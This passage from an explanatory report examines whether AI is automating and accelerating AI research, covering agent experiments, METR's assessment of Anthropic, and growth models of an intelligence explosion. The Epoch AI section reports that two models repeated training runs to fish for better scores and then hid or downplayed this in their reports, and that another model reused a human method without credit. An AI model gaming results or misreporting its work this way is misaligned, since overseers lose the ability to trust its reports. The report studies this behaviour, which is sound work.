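OpenAI has tried something closer to building a successor. In July 2026 it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had worked on the post-training of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the prompt was fairly vague, so Sol had to work out much of the task itself. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page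 document on the models' safety and abilities doesn't mention it.

Luna is weaker than Sol. In the speedrun, it closed 26% of the gap to the human record, 10 percentage points less than Sol. A model that trains a weaker one saves people time, but if this were repeated, each new model would be weaker than the last.

### How common such systems are

Most research on self-improvement is less ambitious than these examples. Of the 1,250 papers Chen and colleagues surveyed, 393 concern systems that improve while in use. Some of these systems rewrite their harnesses, but others only revise an answer. Another 340 papers are about models that learn from data or rewards they generate themselves, and 318 are about improving whatever judges the results. Automating research is the subject of 139, or 11%, and the remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety. One person sorted the papers with the help of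 keyword rules, so the counts are approximate. They also exclude anything AI companies keep private.

Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works about as well as the available checks. A model can train itself on programming tasks because a computer can run the code and see whether it works. In Absolute Zero, an example given by Liu and colleagues, a model invents its own programming tasks and learns by solving them. However, models that review their own reasoning without outside feedback often make it worse. Researchers have responded by adding outside checks, which Chen and colleagues call a "retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". In most of the systems they surveyed, people still audit the results.

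A community has nevertheless formed around the more ambitious goal. The organisers of the first formal workshop on RSI, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026, expected more than 500 people. David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the 25 interviews, called the work "unconscionable" and said people were treating it like an obscure mathematics problem. Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's main contact, agreed that the event could have put more emphasis on safety. He said that RSI was still at an early stage and that research on making it safe would be very welcome.

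Some of this community is preparing larger experiments. OpenRSI, a project with partners at the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley, is designing tasks in which a single run can use more than 20,000 hours of computing time on an Nvidia H100 chip. Agents try to improve a human-written recipe for training a model, and fixed programs check the results. These runs could show whether gains on tiny models carry over to larger ones, but they would leave open whether AI can do research that programs can't score.

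### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that required more originality than a speedrun. Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had never seen the paper about it and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, to devise a new training method, write the code, run experiments and analyse them, with the aim of beating a strong existing method.

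Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human gain, but its method made training much slower. At equal training time the figure was 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, though their notes show they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Someone therefore has to check the work carefully, which uses up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

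The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did better, but they had probably been trained on the human paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 couldn't match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. So the models had trouble making a good idea work, as well as coming up with one.

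The 15% is limited evidence. Epoch AI has so far used only one human invention, and it chose one that had already succeeded. Most attempts to invent a training method never lead to a notable paper, so a typical researcher with the same budget might also have failed. Fable 5's score may also be too low. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have affected Epoch AI's test. Owen and Bye themselves think that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

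### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that, unlike Epoch AI's task, gave them no number to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked a lead author of each to review the results as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs, further credit for chips, and full internet access.

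The agents handled the engineering without human help, except with a bug in the harness. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The research was much worse than the engineering. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1, and both reviewers clearly recommended rejection. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had concluded that no signal inside the model could work after a few had failed. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit.

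The agents gave up on their best ideas too early. The personality agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours, when a quick test gave encouraging results. The other agent used artificial data to rule out six approaches within 14 hours, and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining days. Both agents spent less than half of their budgets. AI reviewers kept criticising the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

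Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. Sol found a more realistic dataset but again made no original contribution. It had the opposite budgeting problem and spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left.

Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, these agents reported their negative results honestly. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error. The difference may be because Epoch AI's agents could raise a score by repeating runs, which can't get a weak paper past its reviewers.

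Two papers are a very small sample, and the design could have been unfair to the agents. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The reviewers had spent months on their questions, while the agents had six days. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Kapoor and Narayanan, who conceived the project, are known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, and the team acknowledges that this could have influenced its choices. The team published the reviews and most of the logs so others can check.

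AI systems have done better in blind peer review. One of three papers from the AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop in 2025. The company Intology reported that a major language-research conference had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi, though people helped to prepare the manuscript. However, reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes. The judgement of someone who has spent months on the same question is better evidence than peer review, despite the risk of bias.

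### Where research taste fails

Many of the people Field interviewed expected ideas to be harder to automate than execution. In the experiments, the agents' first hypotheses struck both original authors as reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and the agents could run whatever experiments they planned. The agents went wrong on decisions that seem to fall between ideas and execution: whether a test was good enough to rule out an idea, which criticism mattered most, and when to abandon a project.

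The AI reviewers did somewhat better. They noticed many of the flaws that the human reviewers later considered fatal, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them alongside trivial complaints. The reviewer built into the agents' harness mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI that can reliably recognise good research could be used to train better researchers, which might lead to fast progress. They can't tell whether the AI reviewers had that ability, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

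Even a perfect reviewer would have only part of research taste. Chen and colleagues distinguish between judging a result and choosing what is worth judging, and better checking helps only with the first. An AI could reliably recognise correct answers but still be unable to tell which question would matter most for the next model.

Newer models may be overcoming some of these weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues supported their diagnosis with an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models did not improve at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even with a notepad. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three later models, including Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over just ten games. A game gives clearer feedback than a research project, but the newer result removes one piece of evidence that models can't learn from their failures.

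Epoch AI has also been testing models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 had reached 82%. But no model fully met the standard for employees on any task. In research, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. Kirgis and colleagues had seen much the same problems with older models. *rTaste* (2026) directly tests agents' judgement at the early stage of research, so future comparisons need not rely on a handful of papers.

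### Which of the five claims the systems support

The systems are clear evidence for the first claim, that AI assists research. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training, and Karpathy's agent improved code he had already tuned by hand.

The evidence supports the second claim, that AI automates research, only for some kinds of research. Agents can do nearly all the work when people have chosen the problem and a program can score the answer. For instance, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had developed them on. The evidence so far is against the claim for open-ended questions, but it comes from very few tests, mostly of models that companies have since replaced.

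How much this matters depends on how much of AI R&D is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from improving measurable quantities, such as training speed, agents could automate a large share of it even if they never write a good paper. If progress depends on occasional new ideas like Muon, agents that search faster would run short of things to try.

No system supports the third claim, that a total recursive system exists. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to improving its own improver, but it depends on a language model that it can't retrain. Sol helped to train only a weaker model, and only in the later stage of training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes AI systems proposing and testing their own ideas in some company projects, while people still set the priorities and decide which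 results to pursue.

The experiments provide no evidence for the last two claims, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion. Acceleration would show up only over several generations of systems, each building the next, with chips and staff held fixed. Fable 5's slowing progress in the speedrun isn't evidence against acceleration either, because the same model worked on the same problem throughout.

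## Is AI already speeding up research inside the AI companies?

An agent that can't finish a good research project alone can still save a researcher days of work, so tests of autonomous agents are a poor guide to how much faster AI companies now work. Most of the better evidence comes from inside the companies, and it seems to conflict. Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up have ranged from 4 to 12 times. METR thinks the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant acceleration. Some of this conflict may be real, but much of it arises because people are measuring different things. A company that writes code faster may not do research much faster, and even if it does, its models may not improve faster by the same multiple.

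### Eight times as much code

At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The estimate that Claude writes more than 80% of merged code is probably a little low, because the rest includes code that ordinary programs generate automatically. Anthropic's leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more when they count scripts and experimental code.

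Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. A model may use 200 lines where a careful engineer would use 50. Because models make code easy to produce, people also request work that they would never have thought worth doing by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody was going to spend four years on those errors, so Anthropic gained a useful repair but didn't save four years of labour.

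Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude now also reviews every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Even when agent-written fixes pass the automated tests in SWE-bench, the people who maintain open-source projects would turn down roughly half of them, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*.

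Even so, Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done. The size of the gain depends on how quickly the benefit of extra code shrinks as a researcher produces more of it. If a researcher's output grows with the cube root of the code they produce, eight times the code doubles the output. If it grows only with the sixth root, output rises by about 40%.

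### Asking people, and timing them

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, as they would without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which avoids the problem with the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true figure was "somewhat lower".

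Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, explains what the claim in the title would literally mean. Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. He considers a gain that large very unlikely.

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report's staff survey was little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at estimating their own speed-up. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but relied on other evidence. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly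 before it was fully automated.

Timing people should be more reliable than asking them. In the first half of 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This result is now out of date because companies have replaced those tools several times.

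METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results the following February (METR 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Other developers declined to take part, though this may also have been because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

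The trial depends on people who are willing to work without AI, and those who gain the most from AI are the least willing. METR is therefore looking at other methods, including short, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks. Even a perfect trial of open-source developers would give incomplete evidence about research inside AI companies, because fixing an established program differs from finding a better way to train a model.

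### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR instead measured how fast the models themselves were improving. Anthropic invited it to examine internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Its team saw data on compute and staffing, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try out those models.

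METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies publicly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (barely an acceleration) to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Most of the team still settled on roughly a doubling for well-specified tasks, partly because of evidence it couldn't publish. The team wouldn't have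 been surprised by either 1.3 or 3.

The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that Mythos Preview might have used an unusual amount of training compute, since it seemed to belong to a new, larger class of model. Progress could then slow again once compute returned to its trend. Newer unreleased models have kept up the faster pace, which counts against that explanation.

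The acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons for the difference, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would support the higher estimate. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, so almost any recovery would look like an acceleration.

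### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

On a simple reading, METR's tentative estimate of AI's share of the speed-up, 80%, means 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The team thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff have no agreed figure. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote that AI is speeding up its research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

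A new technique can also change the pace of AI progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR therefore has to separate the effect of AI assistance from that of whatever else Anthropic's researchers discovered in the same year.

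Compute is the other obvious suspect. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. But companies also use compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this makes a large difference. He borrows a model from Greenblatt in which

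speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, from people or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. If C stays on its old trend, tripling the speed takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If C triples too, three times the labour is enough. Tadepalli reasons that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments as AI gave its researchers more to test. Allowing for that, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

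AI companies have had both an incentive to buy chips and the money to do so. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026.

If AI created the demand for those chips, some of what the chips achieved could fairly be credited to AI. It is reasonable to count this when explaining why Anthropic sped up, but it doesn't support the case for self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition has to continue without any growth in compute.

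Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

### Just under two, or just over?

The exact speedup matters because one of Anthropic's safety rules depends on it. The rule is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress once capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, as long as AI is plausibly the cause.

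In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests had grown too easy to measure further gains. A private version of the report was less firm. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under two times, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still called a speedup above two "plausible". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

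METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the review and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

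The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. A company that waits for clear proof that it has passed two may already be far past it. Anthropic's published estimates also rose quickly, from at least 1.5 in a document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later one, and METR then estimated 1.9. Part of that rise reflects newer models entering the data, so it isn't a month-by-month record of research getting faster.

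### From a tenfold gain to less than a twofold one

In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, staff said on average that the company's best model made them about 12 times faster. METR treats this as very loose evidence. But individual staff could be working that much faster even if the company's models were improving only twice as fast.

Suppose a research project takes 20 weeks. The researcher spends ten of them writing code, preparing data and analysing results, and the other ten waiting for training runs and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the first kind of work ten times faster, those ten weeks shrink to one and the project takes 11 weeks, making it about 1.8 times faster overall. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would only be twice as fast.

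The speedup in overall AI progress is smaller still. If algorithms provide only half of that progress, research that runs 1.8 times as fast raises the overall pace to about 1.4 times what it was.

In practice, though, researchers change how they work on a project when they have AI. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI. The extra experiments may find something the original plan would have missed, in which case the example understates the gain, or they may find nothing useful.

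Cotra estimates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of overall progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times. She means that each researcher would seem to get ten working days for every day that passes in the outside world.

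Her figure of ten is close to the twelve from the emoji polls, but both numbers are rough, so the match is only weak confirmation. Tadepalli's objection could also change her result. If Anthropic increased its experimental compute faster than before, far less extra labour would produce the same doubling.

Anthropic regularly gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a real-world gain in training speed, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

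Claude's judgement has improved less. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, then compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often improve on a researcher's poor decision but would also frequently replace a good one with something worse.

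### Why Google DeepMind saw no acceleration

Google DeepMind's figures are the best evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

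About six weeks later the lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The Financial Times interview appeared in Arabic under the headline *DeepMind: Our AI Models Develop Themselves* (Morris, 2026), while The News International ran a headline crediting AI with "faster Gemini releases". A company can release models more often without improving them faster, by dividing a year's progress into six launches instead of two. AI can also contribute to every new model without changing the trend, if each improvement is harder to find than the last and the help only offsets that. Kavukcuoglu may have seen newer results than the October report covered, but he was speaking as the head of a company that calls leadership in AI its top priority, and for now the index is better evidence than the interview.

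OpenAI's published figures are harder to compare with the other two companies' figures. The growing output of OpenAI's agents is good evidence that they are now part of its daily research. But measuring how much agents write has the same weakness as counting lines of code, and the amount can't be converted into a rate of progress.

| What someone measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level | Counts quantity, including work of little value |
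| Anthropic researchers' own estimates, March 2026 | 4 times the output | People judge their own speed-up badly |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates, October 2026 | 12 times faster | Informal emoji votes |
| Time open-source developers took in METR's second trial | 4% to 18% less | Developers withheld tasks that suited AI |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other assumptions |
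| The same growth with all developers included | 1.4 times | Depends on how far each company tunes for benchmarks |
| Growth of Google DeepMind's capability index | No significant change | The company's own index |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both be right, since they describe different companies. Anthropic may use its models more effectively, or may have had more unusually good ideas that year. The two indices may also weight skills differently. Forecasting AI Futures warned that Anthropic might optimise more heavily for the benchmarks in its own index, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. A company that had already sped up in 2024 or 2025 would also show less change afterwards than one coming out of a slow period.

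Epoch AI's public index scores both companies' released models on the same scale. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and slightly behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It was the closest Gemini had been to the lead since February. Google, which had reported no significant speed-up from AI, was therefore gaining on Anthropic, which may have doubled its pace. Google could have compensated with more compute, and catching up may be easier than leading. Either way, any large speed-up from AI had not yet given Anthropic a commanding lead in public models.

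The evidence strongly supports a large gain in engineering. It moderately supports the claim that AI has made Anthropic's models improve faster, though probably by somewhat less than the full doubling, because hiring and experimental compute account for an unknown part of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but this doesn't settle whether the speed-up could sustain itself without more chips and staff. The evidence for a speed-up across the whole industry is weaker. It consists of the 1.4 estimate and one company's records, and Google DeepMind's index is evidence against a speed-up.

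## What would make the loop run away?

For the loop to run away, each improvement has to speed up the search for further improvements by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding them. Otherwise, AI could double the speed of research at a company, and the extra speed could still fade once the company stopped buying chips. Economists and computer scientists have expressed this condition in equations.

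### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A stand for the capability of AI, leaving aside for now how anyone would measure it. The standard model is

dA/dt = k · A^p

The left side is how fast A rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. If p is 0, better AI does not speed up research, and A rises by the same amount every year.

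If p is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so A grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, like savings at a fixed interest rate. If p is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains still get larger, but the percentage growth rate falls. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dividing line to define self-sustaining acceleration.

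Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

After one year, the three cases are close enough that they might be hard to distinguish on a noisy benchmark. After four years, the highest is more than 160 times the lowest. When p is 1.2, the first doubling takes nearly eight months and each later one takes about 13% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. When p is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so A keeps growing but never runs away.

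The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out a convenient formula for the explosive case. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he writes the exponent as (n + 1)/n and finds, for the same starting values, that

A = (n / (n − t))^n

where t is the time in years. The singularity comes at year n. An exponent of 1.2 means that n is 5, and an exponent of 1.01 means that n is 100. So a loop can satisfy the condition for running away and still take a century to do it. Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity, and then found that any exponent above 1 would do.

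### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models get p from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. If the exponent λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If it is lower, progress less than doubles because researchers partly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so percentage growth falls. Jones explained steady growth in the past by arguing that technology also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

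AI could supply them much faster. Chan and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which better AI enlarges the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI. To put this into Jones's equation, suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures its efficiency, meaning how much AI labour one unit of compute can provide. The workforce is then compute times efficiency, or L = C · A, and the equation becomes

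dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1 − β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays fixed, δ · C^λ is a constant and does the job of k. The exponent is therefore

p = 1 + λ − β

and the loop runs away if λ is greater than β.

Suppose λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, which is the p = 1.2 case in the table. When efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but they make only about 1.62 times as much progress because some of their work overlaps. New ideas also become harder to find, which divides the percentage growth rate by about 1.41. Growth ends up about 15% faster than before the doubling. With β = 0.9 and the same λ, p would be 0.8, and growth would slow with each doubling.

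Other authors write the same condition as λ/β > 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses r for this ratio, whereas Ord uses r for the exponent called p here. In the example, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2. Both are above 1, so the loop runs away by either measure, but using 1.4 as the exponent in the growth equation would give a singularity after two and a half years instead of five.

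Ord calls this a model of an "efficiency explosion", or a "labour explosion", because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the model also assumes that AI can already do everything human researchers do, which favours an explosion.

### What changes the outcome, and what only changes the date

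A one-time purchase of chips increases k but does not change p. In the example, doubling the compute would bring the singularity in about three years instead of five. If p were 0.8, the same purchase would permanently speed up progress but not make it run away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. A company can therefore progress very fast without a self-amplifying loop. Such a loop can also start so slowly that nobody notices it.

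Additional feedback loops do change p. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the separate loops add up. In the equation above, 1 − β comes from new ideas building on old ones and λ from AI labour. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

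Burtsev also considers loops that run between companies. Suppose that each improvement at either of two rival companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other. Neither company could keep the process going alone, because 0.7 is less than 1, but the two could do so together, because each improvement leads to 1.2 others in total. Hanson may be right that shared ideas would stop any one project from pulling far ahead, but the same sharing could make the industry as a whole run away.

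A company might try to weaken the loop by putting some of its AI workforce on safety research. Li and colleagues calculate that diverting a constant share, however large, only delays the singularity, because it reduces k but not p. To prevent the singularity, the share has to keep rising. With their illustrative parameter values, a company could turn the singularity into exponential growth by diverting 47% of its AI labour once AI was ten times as capable as today, and 85% once it was a thousand times as capable. They also construct a case in which nearly all the labour eventually goes to oversight and capability grows only exponentially, but oversight still keeps falling further behind.

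### A round of improvement takes time

In Jones's equation, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. A robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it had, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but a training run consists of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones.

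Trammell therefore adds a limit, which better tools can raise, on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce, the usual result still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises more slowly than both, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause an explosion, but nobody has properly measured how fast the limit would rise.

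In August 2026, Ord objected to the mathematics itself, because in the equation dA/dt = k · A^p an improvement helps to produce the next one immediately. In practice, people or machines first have to develop the improvement, train a model with it and put that model to work. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, by analogy with the time between parents and children or between one infection and the next.

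Suppose that p is still 1.2, but AI improves in generations of exactly one year. Each new generation's capability is the old capability plus the old capability to the power 1.2:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ^1.2

A starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one year, 4.3 after two, 10 after three and 26 after four. In the smooth version, it was 3,125 after four years. After five years, when the smooth version is infinite, A is 76.

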